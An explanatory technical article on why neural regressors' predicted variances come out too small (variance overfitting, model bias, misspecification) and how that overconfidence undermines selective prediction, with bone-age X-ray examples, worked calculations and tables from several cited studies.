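# Overconfident uncertainty estimates in neural regression and their effect on selective prediction

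## What is an overconfident regressor, and what does selective prediction need from it?

A neural regressor is a neural network that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a price or a temperature, from other data. Many neural regressors also estimate how far off each prediction may be. A selective prediction system uses this estimate to decide when to withhold an answer and leave the case to a person or another procedure. Because the estimate comes from the same fitted model that makes the errors, it can be too small exactly where the model is wrong. A regressor is overconfident when its uncertainty estimates are smaller than its errors warrant, and a selective prediction system that relies on them will give answers it should withhold.

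Radiologists, for example, assess a child's bone age by judging how mature the skeleton looks in an X-ray of the left hand and wrist. A gap between bone age and actual age can point to a growth or hormonal disorder, as *Fully Automated Bone Age Assessment on Large-Scale Hand X-Ray Dataset* explains. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) describe what a radiologist would want from a model: a number for the report, a plausible range for judging whether that number fits the child's actual age, and, for some images (such as those with an odd pose or a rare condition), a referral for manual reading instead of an estimate.

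### Predictive distributions and intervals

A network that outputs a single number gives no range, so the usual remedy is to add a second output. In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) replaced the last layer of each of three standard image networks with two layers, one for a predicted mean and one for a predicted variance. One of their training sets contained 6,811 hand images from a public bone-age collection. For each hand image, the predicted mean and variance are those of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve over the child's possible bone ages. This curve is the predictive distribution, the probability distribution a model assigns to the target for a given input.

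The mean and variance determine a 90% interval, because a Gaussian puts 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. Suppose the network outputs a mean of 120 months and a variance of 36 squared months for some child. The standard deviation is 6 months, and 1.645 × 6 is about 9.9, so the interval runs from 110.1 to 129.9 months, or roughly from nine years two months to ten years ten months. These magnitudes are realistic. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 6 months have an average size of 4.8 months, and *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Bone Age Assessment* lists a network with a mean error of 4.56 months on images from the same collection.

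A network can also output the two ends of the interval directly. In quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, a model learns to predict chosen percentiles of the target for each input, such as the 5th and 95th. The interval between them need not be symmetric, and the method doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. The interval's width serves as the uncertainty estimate, as the variance does in the Gaussian case.

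### Two kinds of uncertainty

Bone age may be hard to predict because the X-ray does not fully determine the recorded age. That age is a radiologist's reading, and radiologists differ, so two nearly identical images can have different labels. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Prediction may also be hard because the network has learned the wrong relation between images and ages, and this is epistemic uncertainty.

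Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. Write Y for the target and x for the input. Aleatoric uncertainty is Var(Y | x), the variance of the target among all cases that share the input x, under the true distribution. Everything else that makes a prediction uncertain is epistemic. The split depends on the inputs. In their example, the roll of a die is pure chance to someone who knows nothing about the throw, but fully predictable to someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity. Similarly, adding the child's sex to the X-ray as an input would change the distribution of bone ages given the input, and could change which uncertainty counts as aleatoric and which as epistemic.

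More data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Of its several sources, model bias matters most for overconfidence. Model bias is the gap between the true conditional mean, which is the average bone age of all children with a given X-ray, and the average prediction for that X-ray if the same network were trained many times on fresh samples of children. One cause is misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true conditional distribution. But Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a network flexible enough to represent the truth can still be biased, because its training set is finite and because training usually includes regularization, which favors simpler functions. They count both bias and the scatter between training runs as epistemic uncertainty.

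### Interval coverage and overconfidence

Interval coverage is the share of targets that fall inside their prediction intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90%. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident, while higher coverage means the intervals are wider than they need to be. Coverage has to be measured over many cases, because a single interval either contains its target or doesn't, which can't show whether the stated 90% is accurate.

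Laves and colleagues found that the 90% intervals of a DenseNet-201 network contained the true age for only about 50% of the 4,000 bone-age test images. The variance used to compute these intervals already included epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off.

The worked interval reaches 9.9 months either side of the mean. If it contained only half of the errors, and they were Gaussian and centred on zero, 9.9 months would be 0.674 standard deviations. The standard deviation would therefore be 9.9 / 0.674, or about 14.6 months, rather than the stated 6. An interval that did contain 90% of the errors would run from 96 to 144 months, and "between eight and twelve years old" is much less useful to a doctor than "about ten".

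Interval coverage is an average, so it can hide overconfidence in part of the data. If a model's 90% intervals contain the target for 99% of the children in one half of the data and 81% in the other, total coverage is exactly 90%, but the model is overconfident about the second half. For a system that has to decide case by case, this overconfidence matters more than total coverage.

The word "coverage" also has two meanings. In work on prediction intervals it means the share of targets that fall inside their intervals, while in work on selective prediction it usually means the share of inputs the system answers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses both senses within a few lines, with "coverage guarantee" for the intervals and "selective coverage" for the inputs answered. A claim of "90% coverage" might therefore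 mean that the intervals contain 90% of targets, or only that the system abstains on 10% of inputs. Rubi and Katz never use the word unqualified. Using *interval coverage* for the first sense and *acceptance rate* for the second avoids the ambiguity.

### Selective prediction

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on character recognition. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen, 2023) divides selective regression into a predictor, which maps each input to a number, and a selection rule, which determines whether the system answers or abstains. Usually, the system answers only when an uncertainty score is below a threshold.

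Two quantities describe the result. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs the system answers. The selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone, where the loss is often the squared error:

selective risk = (sum of losses on answered inputs) / (number of answered inputs)

Suppose a hospital's system reads 800 of 1,000 X-rays and refers the other 200. Its acceptance rate is 80%, and its selective risk is the mean squared error over the 800. Neither number means much alone, because a system can get a very low selective risk by answering only a few easy cases.

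### The optimal rule for squared loss

Which inputs should the system decline? Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, worked out the answer for squared loss. Let m(x) be the true conditional mean and σ²(x) the true conditional variance, and suppose the system answers input x with some number a. The error Y − a is the sum of Y − m(x), which is noise, and m(x) − a, which is the system's own mistake. Squaring and averaging over all cases with input x gives

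E[(Y − a)² | x] = σ²(x) + (m(x) − a)²

The cross term drops out because the noise averages to zero. The best answer is a = m(x), where the expected squared error is still σ²(x).

Suppose each abstention incurs a penalty λ. For a given X-ray x, the best possible answer, m(x), has an expected loss of σ²(x), so the optimal system answers with m(x) when σ²(x) ≤ λ and abstains otherwise. Making the best choice for each input minimizes the overall loss, because that loss is an average over inputs and the choice at one input does not constrain the choice at another.

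Suppose four X-rays have true variances of 16, 25, 49 and 144 squared months, and abstaining carries a penalty of 81, the same as a nine-month error. The system answers the first three, whose variances are below 81, and refers the fourth. Its selective risk is (16 + 25 + 49) / 3 = 30, a typical error of about five and a half months. Answering all four would raise the average to 58.5, a typical error of more than seven and a half months.

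In practice, few people can put a number on how bad an abstention is, but many know how many referrals their staff can handle. Denis and colleagues therefore also solve the problem with the acceptance rate fixed in advance. The optimal system answers the inputs with the lowest true variance, up to that rate. Any other choice would leave out some input while answering one with higher variance, and swapping the two would lower the average variance. The proof assumes that the variance has a continuous distribution across inputs, to avoid ties. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, prove a similar result for systems that output a whole distribution, using a measure of the true distribution's spread instead of the variance.

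### The plug-in assumption

The optimal rule needs m(x) and σ²(x), which are unknown, so people replace them with the model's own estimates, the predicted mean f(x) and the predicted variance v(x). The system answers with f(x) when v(x) is below the threshold. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule.

Most selective regression works this way or nearly so. According to Rubi and Katz, existing methods threshold an uncertainty score from an already trained model, apart from a few experiments with learned selection rules. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) uses one network that outputs both a forecast and its variance, and all three of the proposed abstention strategies use that variance. *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT* estimates age from collarbone scans with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from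 different random starts. Its uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and at an abstention rate of 20% the system drops the fifth of the cases where the networks disagree most.

Denis and colleagues proved that the plug-in rule's expected loss approaches the optimum as the data grow, provided that f converges to m and v to σ². They also give an exact formula for its excess loss before then, at the rejection penalty λ that corresponds to the chosen acceptance rate. The excess is the average of (m(x) − f(x))² over the inputs the system answers, plus a penalty of |σ²(x) − λ| for every input where its decision differs from the optimal one. In one of their experiments, support vector machines (an older kind of learning algorithm) estimated both quantities on a small set of fish-toxicity data, and the error did not fall steadily as the system rejected more cases.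 They suspected a poor variance estimate. When they kept the predictions but took the variance from a random forest, the error fell as expected.

The predicted variance v can be wrong in two ways. A scale error leaves the inputs in the right order but makes all the scores too small or too large. Suppose v is a quarter of the true variance for each of the four X-rays: 4, 6.25, 12.25 and 36. If the system refers only X-rays with v above 81, it now answers all four, including the one it should refer. If the acceptance rate is fixed at 75%, it still refers the right one, but the expected selective risk computed from the predicted variances is 7.5 instead of 30. A ranking error puts inputs in the wrong order of expected error, so the system can refer the wrong ones even at a fixed acceptance rate.

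Model bias can produce both. By the derivation above, a system with a fixed, imperfect f should answer only when its expected squared error, σ²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))², is at most λ. In the earlier example, the child's predicted mean is 120 months and the predicted variance is 36. If 36 is exactly the true noise variance but the true conditional mean is 128 months, the expected squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, a typical error of ten months. Because 36 is below the threshold of 81, the system answers, although abstaining would have had a lower expected loss. Over many such children, the 90% interval would contain the true age only about 62% of the time.

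Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, make this criticism of the field in general. They write that measures such as conditional variance ignore the model's biases, which can make predictions overconfident and lead people to underestimate the limitations of selective regression. They make this claim in one sentence of their introduction and support it with citations, citing the conceptual paper by Gruber and colleagues for overconfidence. Their experiments compare the errors left by different selection rules, including their own, but do not measure how much bias a predicted variance misses. They are clearly right about the true conditional variance, since σ²(x) contains no term for the model. But a network learns its predicted variance from its own errors, and Jiménez and colleagues argue that this variance therefore includes some of the bias. The criticism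 then applies to a given network only to the extent that v(x) is smaller than the sum of the noise variance and the squared bias.

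## Why does training make predicted variances too small?

A network learns to predict variance from its errors on the training points, which training also makes small by adjusting the network's predictions. Its errors on new inputs are larger, so the variances it predicts for them are too small. In a network with enough parameters, the training errors can fall almost to zero, and the predicted variances fall with them.

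### The Gaussian likelihood

Most networks that output a mean and a variance learn both by maximum likelihood, as David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed in 1994. Training searches for the outputs that make the observed targets as probable as possible. For a Gaussian predictive distribution, that amounts to minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For one training point with input x and target y it is, up to a constant,

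loss = ½ log v(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2v(x))

The second term grows with the error, but a large v makes it smaller. The first term stops the network from outputting a huge variance everywhere. Gradient descent moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the gradient:

gradient for the mean = (f(x) − y) / v(x)

gradient for the variance = (v(x) − (y − f(x))²) / (2v(x)²)

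The residual is y − f(x). Training moves the predicted variance v toward the squared residual, where the gradient with respect to v is zero. If the network cannot distinguish between similar training points, it must give them the same variance, which settles at their average squared residual. This variance is correct as long as the residuals are as large as the errors on new points.

### What happens when the residuals vanish

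If a child's X-ray is labelled 120 months and the network predicts 114 early in training, the squared residual is 36. The loss therefore pulls the predicted variance v towards 36, a standard deviation of six months. Later, the network has fitted this image and predicts 119.9, so the squared residual is 0.01 and v falls towards 0.01. The 90% interval shrinks to about five days either side of the prediction, although radiologists' readings of the image are no more precise than before.

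If the residual reaches zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance v is 1/(2v). This gradient is positive for every v, so each training step lowers v, and the gradient grows as v shrinks. The only term in the loss that penalizes a small variance is a multiple of the squared residual, so it is zero too. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) calls this variance overfitting. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the noise variance changes with the input.) For a new X-ray, the network predicts a variance close to the one it learned for similar training images, even though its error on new images has not fallen.

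If a network fits even one point exactly, the loss can fall without limit, as Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. Restraining the mean does not prevent this, because even a very smooth curve may pass exactly through a target. The network's finite size does not help much either. According to Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, a finite network can still output the smallest positive standard deviation that the computer can represent. In practice, the size of the predicted variances then depends on when training stops.

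### A linear example

This kind of overconfidence can occur even in linear regression with a correct model. Suppose the true relation is linear, the 100 inputs are independent Gaussian variables, and the noise has variance 1. Least squares fits 100 weights to 200 training points, and the model uses the same variance for every prediction. The maximum likelihood estimate of that variance is the mean squared residual on the training points.

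Suppose 200 training targets have noise of variance 1. The noise spreads evenly over 200 directions, and a fit with 100 free weights absorbs the noise in 100 of them, so the variance of the training residuals, which becomes the predicted variance, is about 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. The absorbed noise also moves the weights away from their true values, which increases the error on new points. For Gaussian inputs, this adds 100/(200 − 100 − 1) ≈ 1.01 to the noise variance, so the error variance on new points is about 2.01, roughly four times the predicted variance.

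The nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 × √0.5 = 1.163 on either side of the prediction. The errors have a standard deviation of √2.01 = 1.418, so the interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations on either side and contains about 59% of new targets.

Regier proves a general version, following a 2004 derivation by Bradley Efron. On average, the squared error on a fresh target drawn at the same input exceeds the squared error on the training target by twice the covariance between the training target and its prediction. This covariance measures how much the prediction follows the noise in its own target. In the linear example, the covariance averages 0.5, so the error variance rises from 0.5 on the training targets to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on fresh targets at the same inputs. At new inputs, it rises to 2.01.

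The standard correction divides the sum of squared residuals by 200 − 100 instead of 200. This recovers the noise variance of 1, which is only half the error variance, so the interval would still contain only about 75% of new targets. A full textbook prediction interval also adds the uncertainty in the weights. Neural networks have no equally simple count of how much noise the model has fitted. These corrections would be unnecessary with 1,000 further points that were not used in the fit, because the mean squared residual on those points would be close to 2.01.

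### When a large variance excuses a poor mean

Much of the earlier research dealt with a different failure, in which a large predicted variance v slows the learning of the mean because the gradient for the mean is divided by v. Suppose the network is wrong by 2 months about one child and by 20 months about another, and its predicted variances equal the squared errors, 4 and 400. The gradients for the two means are then 0.5 and 0.05. The worse prediction gets a tenth of the gradient that the better one gets, whereas under plain squared error it would get ten times as much.

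In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on an easy task, a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fit poorly after ten million. The network trained with the Gaussian likelihood first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the leftover error. Then it began to fit one part of the curve, the variance there fell, and those points came to dominate the gradient. Points in the badly fitted region had as little influence as if each were sampled with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

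Such a network is not overconfident, since its large variances match its large errors. A selective prediction system would rightly refer the badly fitted cases, but a better-trained network could have answered many of them. These cases may also be important ones, because when Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how a pushed object moves, the points to which the likelihood loss gave very little weight were those with non-trivial physical interactions.

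"On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks" proposes a remedy called β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by the predicted variance v raised to the power β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the predicted mean f, given target y, becomes (f − y) / v^(1−β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. The paper recommends 0.5 as a starting point. On the moving-object task, β-NLL cut the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

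*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) calls a network faithful if adding a variance output leaves its mean as accurate as that of the same network trained for the mean alone. The paper makes two changes to training. The first multiplies the gradient for the mean by v, which cancels the division by v. The second stops the variance's gradient before it reaches the layers that both outputs share. Every update to the mean is then the same as under squared error, which guarantees that the network is faithful. On a dataset about ship propulsion, with targets scaled to unit variance, the root mean squared error was 0.533 under ordinary likelihood training and 0.0247 under faithful training, the same as for the mean-only network.

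Faithful training does not prevent overconfidence, because it still fits the variance to training residuals. On the Boston housing data, Stirn and colleagues report an average test log-likelihood of −17.4 for the faithful network, compared with −2.04 for ordinary training and −0.97 for a mean-only network with its variance fixed at 1. The faithful network's root mean squared error was only 0.304, so such a low log-likelihood means that some errors were many times the predicted standard deviation.

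Researchers disagree about how often the slow-mean failure occurs. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained networks to approximate particle-physics calculations, where the targets contain no noise. The ordinary Gaussian likelihood gave the most accurate means, ahead of squared error. A third proposed remedy, in which the network outputs f/v and −1/(2v) instead of f and v, gave the least accurate means.

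Wong-Toi and colleagues treat both failures as a matter of regularization. They penalize the weights of the mean network and the variance network separately, then map how the fit changes as the two penalties vary. When the likelihood outweighs both penalties, the mean passes through the training targets and the variances shrink to zero. When the penalty falls mainly on the mean, the mean goes flat and the variance network fits each residual as if it were noise. Very heavy penalties on both produce constant outputs regardless of the data. Good fits lie in a region between these extremes. With weak regularization, the boundary between the two kinds of overfitting is sharp, so a small change in the penalties can move a network from one to the other. A theoretical model from statistical physics reproduces the map, and they use it to reduce the search for good settings from two numbers to one.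 Tuning even one number takes a lot of compute for a very large network. Jordahn and colleagues also doubt that restraining the mean is the right goal, because large networks often predict better after they have fitted every training point exactly.

### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues say a good method should solve three problems together, including variance overfitting and the slow-learning mean. They mostly did not see the slow-learning mean in their own experiments, and they suspect that earlier researchers caused it by stopping training when the validation likelihood was best, before the mean had converged.

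Their third problem, which they call representation collapse, is that a network can discard information it needs to predict the variance. Suppose the mean of the target depends only on one input and the noise variance only on another. Training a network for the mean does not encourage it to keep the second input, so its last layer may have discarded that input. Faithful training is especially vulnerable because it prevents the variance loss from influencing the shared layers. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which atmospheric samples to measure, compromises by letting the variance loss influence those layers at a tenth of its normal weight.

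Jordahn and colleagues first train the network to predict only the mean, using squared error, and then freeze it. They run held-out points through the network, record the features at each layer, and fit a variance for each layer using the same Gaussian likelihood as before. Each variance is a linear function of that layer's features, passed through a curve that keeps it positive. The final predictive distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting Gaussians, which all share one mean. Because the network was never fitted to the held-out targets, the residuals used to fit the variances do not vanish.

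They compared this with four ways of training mean and variance together, on predicting ten molecular properties, the ages of people in photographs, California house prices and the release years of songs. To be fair to the older methods, they multiplied all of each method's variances by a single scale factor, fitted on the same held-out data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on test data before and after this scaling (lower is better).

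| Method | Molecular energy | Age from face | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 28.5 → −2.93 | 27.4 → 3.37 | 0.679 → 0.546 |
| Natural parameters | 20.2 → −2.98 | 54.9 → 3.41 | 0.681 → 0.596 |
| β-NLL | 30.1 → −2.86 | 12.1 → 3.32 | 0.449 → 0.434 |
| Faithful | 27.2 → −2.32 | 104 → 3.60 | 0.494 → 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | 3.25 | 0.519 |

The first numbers in the first two columns are very poor. Multiplying every variance by the best constant k lowers the average loss by ½(k − 1 − log k). For ordinary likelihood training on faces, the loss falls from 27.4 to 3.37, so k is about 53 and the standard deviations are roughly seven times too small, though a few very bad cases can dominate this average. The loss on house prices barely changes. Jordahn and colleagues think this is because those networks stopped training before they had fitted every point,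 which is what we would expect if vanishing residuals make the variances too small.

After the correction, most of the older methods have mean errors similar to those of a network trained with squared error, and their likelihoods are often close to those of the new method. A single scaling factor can help this much only if the collapsed variances were still in roughly the right order. For most of the molecular properties they were, since dropping the molecules with the highest predicted variance lowered the average error on the rest. Faithful training was an exception, as its errors were larger on some of the molecules with the lowest predicted variance. Variance overfitting is therefore often mainly a scale error, which matters less when a system refers a fixed share of cases.

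Fitting the variance afterwards gave the best test likelihood on 10 of the 13 targets. The largest gains were on four molecular energies, where the rescaled older methods produced nearly constant variances. It lost to β-NLL on house prices, on song years (very slightly), and on one molecular property, where the mean-only training had gone badly. Its 90% intervals had an average coverage of 94.3%, so they were somewhat too wide. The method needs little held-out data. With only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, it beat the rescaled networks on one of the energies.

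The evidence for representation collapse is weaker than the name suggests. A linear variance function did worse on the last layer than on the best middle layer for every target. But when Jordahn and colleagues used a well-tuned small neural network on the last layer instead, the gap closed completely on ten of the 13 targets. The last layer usually still contained the information, but in a form that a linear function could not use. The results fit a real loss of information only for one energy and for the face ages.

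The approach also works when the model cannot be retrained. With 10,000 held-out molecules, it improved the negative log-likelihood of two large chemistry models, each trained on at least 100 million molecules. Compared with a constant variance, the value fell from 0.290 to −1.36 for one and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other. Withholding the predictions with the highest variance reduced the average error of the rest almost as fast as withholding those with the largest true errors.

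### Cross-fitting

Holding out points leaves less data for fitting the mean, which is a problem when data are scarce. Regier avoids this by using every point both to fit the mean and as a held-out point. The method is for neural posterior estimation, in which a network infers the hidden quantities behind a simulator's output. With a Gaussian predictive distribution, this is the same problem as regression with a predicted mean and variance.

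The procedure splits the training data into ten parts. In each of ten rounds, a mean network trains on nine parts and predicts the tenth, so every training point gets a residual from a network that was not trained on that point. A second network then learns the variance from these residuals. In the version below, each round averages three mean networks.

The first test problem has 200 hidden quantities, 200 observations, 10,000 training pairs and a known exact answer. Regier measures overconfidence by the average of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. This value should be 1, and it is higher when the network is overconfident.

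| Method | Squared error / variance | Test log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.095 | −141.30 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL (β = 1) | 1.082 | −140.41 | 0.233 |
| Stopped gradients | 1.090 | −141.09 | 0.235 |
| Standard, then rescaled | 1.002 | −140.88 | 0.234 |
| Two stages, training residuals | 1.150 | −129.45 | 0.212 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | −128.42 | 0.212 |
| Exact answer | 1.000 | −122.84 | 0.200 |

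Changing the loss had almost no effect on overconfidence. β-NLL and stopped gradients alter how the variance affects the mean, but both still fit the variance to the residuals of a mean trained on the same points. The stopped-gradient version let the variance influence the shared layers, so it is not quite the faithful method. The two-stage variant with training residuals isolates the cause, because it has the same mean networks as cross-fitting and differs only in the residuals used in the second stage. It is the most overconfident of all the methods.

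Rescaling corrected the overconfidence here too, but it recovered little of the likelihood, which seems to conflict with what Jordahn and colleagues found. The different stopping rules probably explain this. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training when the mean was best and let the variances collapse, so rescaling started from a good mean. Regier stopped standard training when the validation likelihood was best. In one run with a similar network, the likelihood was best at pass 278 through the data, but the mean kept improving until pass 337 while the overconfidence steadily grew. Stopping at pass 278 kept the overconfidence mild but left a worse mean, which rescaling the variances cannot improve.

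The overconfidence was larger on harder problems. On a problem whose noise level varies by orders of magnitude, the ratio was 1.505 with standard training and 1.009 with cross-fitting. If the errors were Gaussian and the ratio the same everywhere, a ratio of 1.505 would mean that 90% intervals contain 82% of targets. On simulated images of galaxies distorted by gravity, cross-fitting reduced the ratio from 1.196 to 0.985 and the mean squared error from 0.124 to 0.043, but increased training time from seven and a half minutes to nearly three hours. On a third test problem, with 20 hidden quantities, standard Gaussian training was already well calibrated, with a ratio of 1.007. Regier expects little benefit when there are few quantities to infer relative to the data, or when a simulator is fast enough to generate fresh examples at every step, since the network then has no old noise to memorize.

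Residuals from unseen points also contain the error in the predicted mean. Regier shows that their average square therefore estimates the full expected squared error. A selection rule should compare this error with its threshold. A variance fitted to these residuals can include model bias if the variance model can represent where the bias is large.

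## What happens when the model cannot represent the truth?

A regressor can be overconfident even with enough training data to prevent memorization, because no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. For example, suppose the target is y = x² plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The model is a straight line, which cannot follow the curve, and it predicts the same variance at every input.

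### Noise plus squared bias

The expected squared error of a fixed prediction f(x) is, as before, σ²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))², the noise variance plus the squared error in the mean. But f(x) depends on which training set the model happened to get. Write f̄(x) for the average prediction over many training sets of the same size. The error in the mean then splits into two parts, m − f = (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f). After squaring and averaging over training sets, the cross term drops out, because f̄ − f averages to zero. This leaves

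expected squared error = σ²(x) + (m(x) − f̄(x))² + Var(f(x))

The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias, and the variance of the prediction from one training set to the next. If the number of parameters stays fixed, more data shrinks the last term towards zero, and the expected squared error approaches the noise variance plus the squared bias.

In the example, m(x) is x². Because the parabola is symmetric and inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative, the best line is flat. Its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. The bias is therefore x² − 1/3, which is −0.33 in the middle of the range and 0.67 at either end.

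With 100 training points, the height of the fitted line at x = 1 varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.074. With 10,000 points this falls to 0.0074, but the bias is still 0.67. Noise in the targets alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.02 with 100 points. Most of the variation comes from the inputs, because a few extra training points near x = 1 tilt the line upward. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) attributes this effect to misspecification. If the true relation were a straight line, the choice of inputs would not tilt the fit in this way.

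### The closest model

If the model class does not contain the true distribution, maximum likelihood with unlimited data finds the member of the class closest to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical. The average negative log-likelihood equals the divergence from the true distribution to the model's, plus the entropy of the true distribution. That entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimizing the loss minimizes the divergence. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts that Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982 proved that, under suitable conditions, the fitted parameters converge to the values that minimize the divergence.

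For a Gaussian with constant variance, the closest member of the family has the line with the smallest average squared error, and its variance equals that error. In the example, the squared bias averages 4/45, or about 0.089, and the noise adds 0.01. The fitted variance is therefore 0.099, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31 and a 90% interval from −0.18 to 0.85 at every input.

| Input x | True mean | Expected squared error | Predicted variance | Targets inside the 90% interval |
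|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 97% |
| ±0.58 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 100% |
| ±0.9 | 0.81 | 0.237 | 0.099 | 66% |
| ±1 | 1 | 0.454 | 0.099 | 7% |
| All inputs | 0.33 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 91% |

The intervals contain 91% of all test targets, so checking coverage over the whole test set would reveal no problem. At x = ±1, only 7% of targets fall inside the interval, because the average target there is 1 and the interval ends at 0.85. The predicted variance matches the squared error on average, but it is about ten times too large at x = ±0.58 and less than a quarter of the right size at x = ±1.

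*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes to measure how misspecification affects uncertainty by subtracting the true uncertainty from that of the best model in the class. The difference can be positive or negative. Here, measured in variance, it is positive at every input, because the best model's variance is 0.099 and the noise variance is 0.01. The model is still overconfident at the ends of the input range, where its errors come mostly from bias.

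The closest model also depends on where the training inputs lie. If x ran only from 0 to 1, the best line would be x − 1/6, with a standard deviation of 0.12, even though the relation between x and y would be the same.

### When the predicted variance absorbs the bias

Now keep the line at 1/3 but let the predicted variance change freely with x. The Gaussian likelihood moves the variance at each input to the average squared residual there, which is 0.01 + (x² − 1/3)². At x = ±1 this is 0.454, exactly the expected squared error. The 90% interval at x = 1 now extends 1.11 on either side of the line and contains practically every target. It contains more than 90% because the error there is a nearly constant offset of 0.67, while the interval assumes a Gaussian spread around zero. The mean is as biased as before, but the model is no longer overconfident. (Training the line and the variance together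 would also move the line.)

Bahl and colleagues derive the same result for neural networks. If each network's mean has a fixed bias and some random variation from training, its predicted variance tends towards the sum of the squared bias, the noise variance and the variance from training. They treat the bias as if it were Gaussian, and warn that intervals will be miscalibrated if it is a constant offset or is skewed.

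The particle-physics targets contain no noise, so the errors come almost entirely from the networks. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units strongly overestimated the largest values. Training for ten times as long did not change this bias. Using three layers of 128 units reduced it by up to a factor of a hundred, which suggests that limited capacity was the main cause. Some bias remained at the largest values even in the bigger networks, because the training set contained few examples of them.

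A similar effect occurs in models that do not assume a Gaussian. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) studies models that generate samples of the target by moving random noise along learned paths. When such a model underfits, its mean is too smooth and its samples vary too much, even when the data have almost no noise. Both faults shrink as the model learns finer detail. The extra variance looks like noise in the target, but a better model could remove it.

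A biased mean therefore makes the predicted variance too small only when something prevents the variance from absorbing the bias. The variance function may be too rigid, like the constant variance in the example, or the data used to fit it may not show the bias. A mean that passes through every training target leaves no training residuals, however wrong it is between those points. Bahl and colleagues give another case, a constant shift in all the training targets. If every radiologist who labelled a bone-age dataset read six months too high, a network could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be six months off for every child. Testing on held-out images labelled by the same radiologists would not reveal the error.

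### The wrong shape of distribution

A model can also predict the right mean but the wrong distribution around it. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler et al., 2021) tests this with targets that fall into two groups. For each input x between −4 and 4, the target is x³ + 50 or x³ − 50 with equal probability, plus noise with a variance of 9. Steering at a fork in the road is similar, since a driver can go left or right but would crash by steering for the average of the two.

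The table compares three models by their average negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better), for this task and three others. The first is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, and training it amounts to training with squared error. The second is a Gaussian with a predicted variance. The third is a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one and can represent two groups.

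| Task | Fixed variance | Predicted variance | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, 20 training points | 2.70 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Two groups, 50 training points | 144.46 | 5.40 | 3.82 |
| Two groups, two-dimensional target | 8.46 | 8.45 | 7.97 |
| Steering angle from camera images | −2.00 | −2.76 | −2.91 |

On the two-group task, the best Gaussian has mean x³ and variance 50² + 9 = 2,509. Its 90% interval extends 82 on either side of the mean and contains essentially every target, so it is not overconfident. But the interval's width of 165 is much larger than necessary, since two intervals, one around each group, could contain 90% of the targets with a total width of 20. The mean is also a poor prediction because almost no targets lie near it.

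The fixed-variance network is severely overconfident. Its loss of 144.46 corresponds to a variance of 9, which is the noise within each group, and a 90% interval with that variance contains almost no targets. Raising the variance to 2,509 would lower the loss to about 5.3, while the lowest possible loss is about 3.2. Most of the excess loss therefore comes from the variance being too small, and much less comes from the Gaussian shape.

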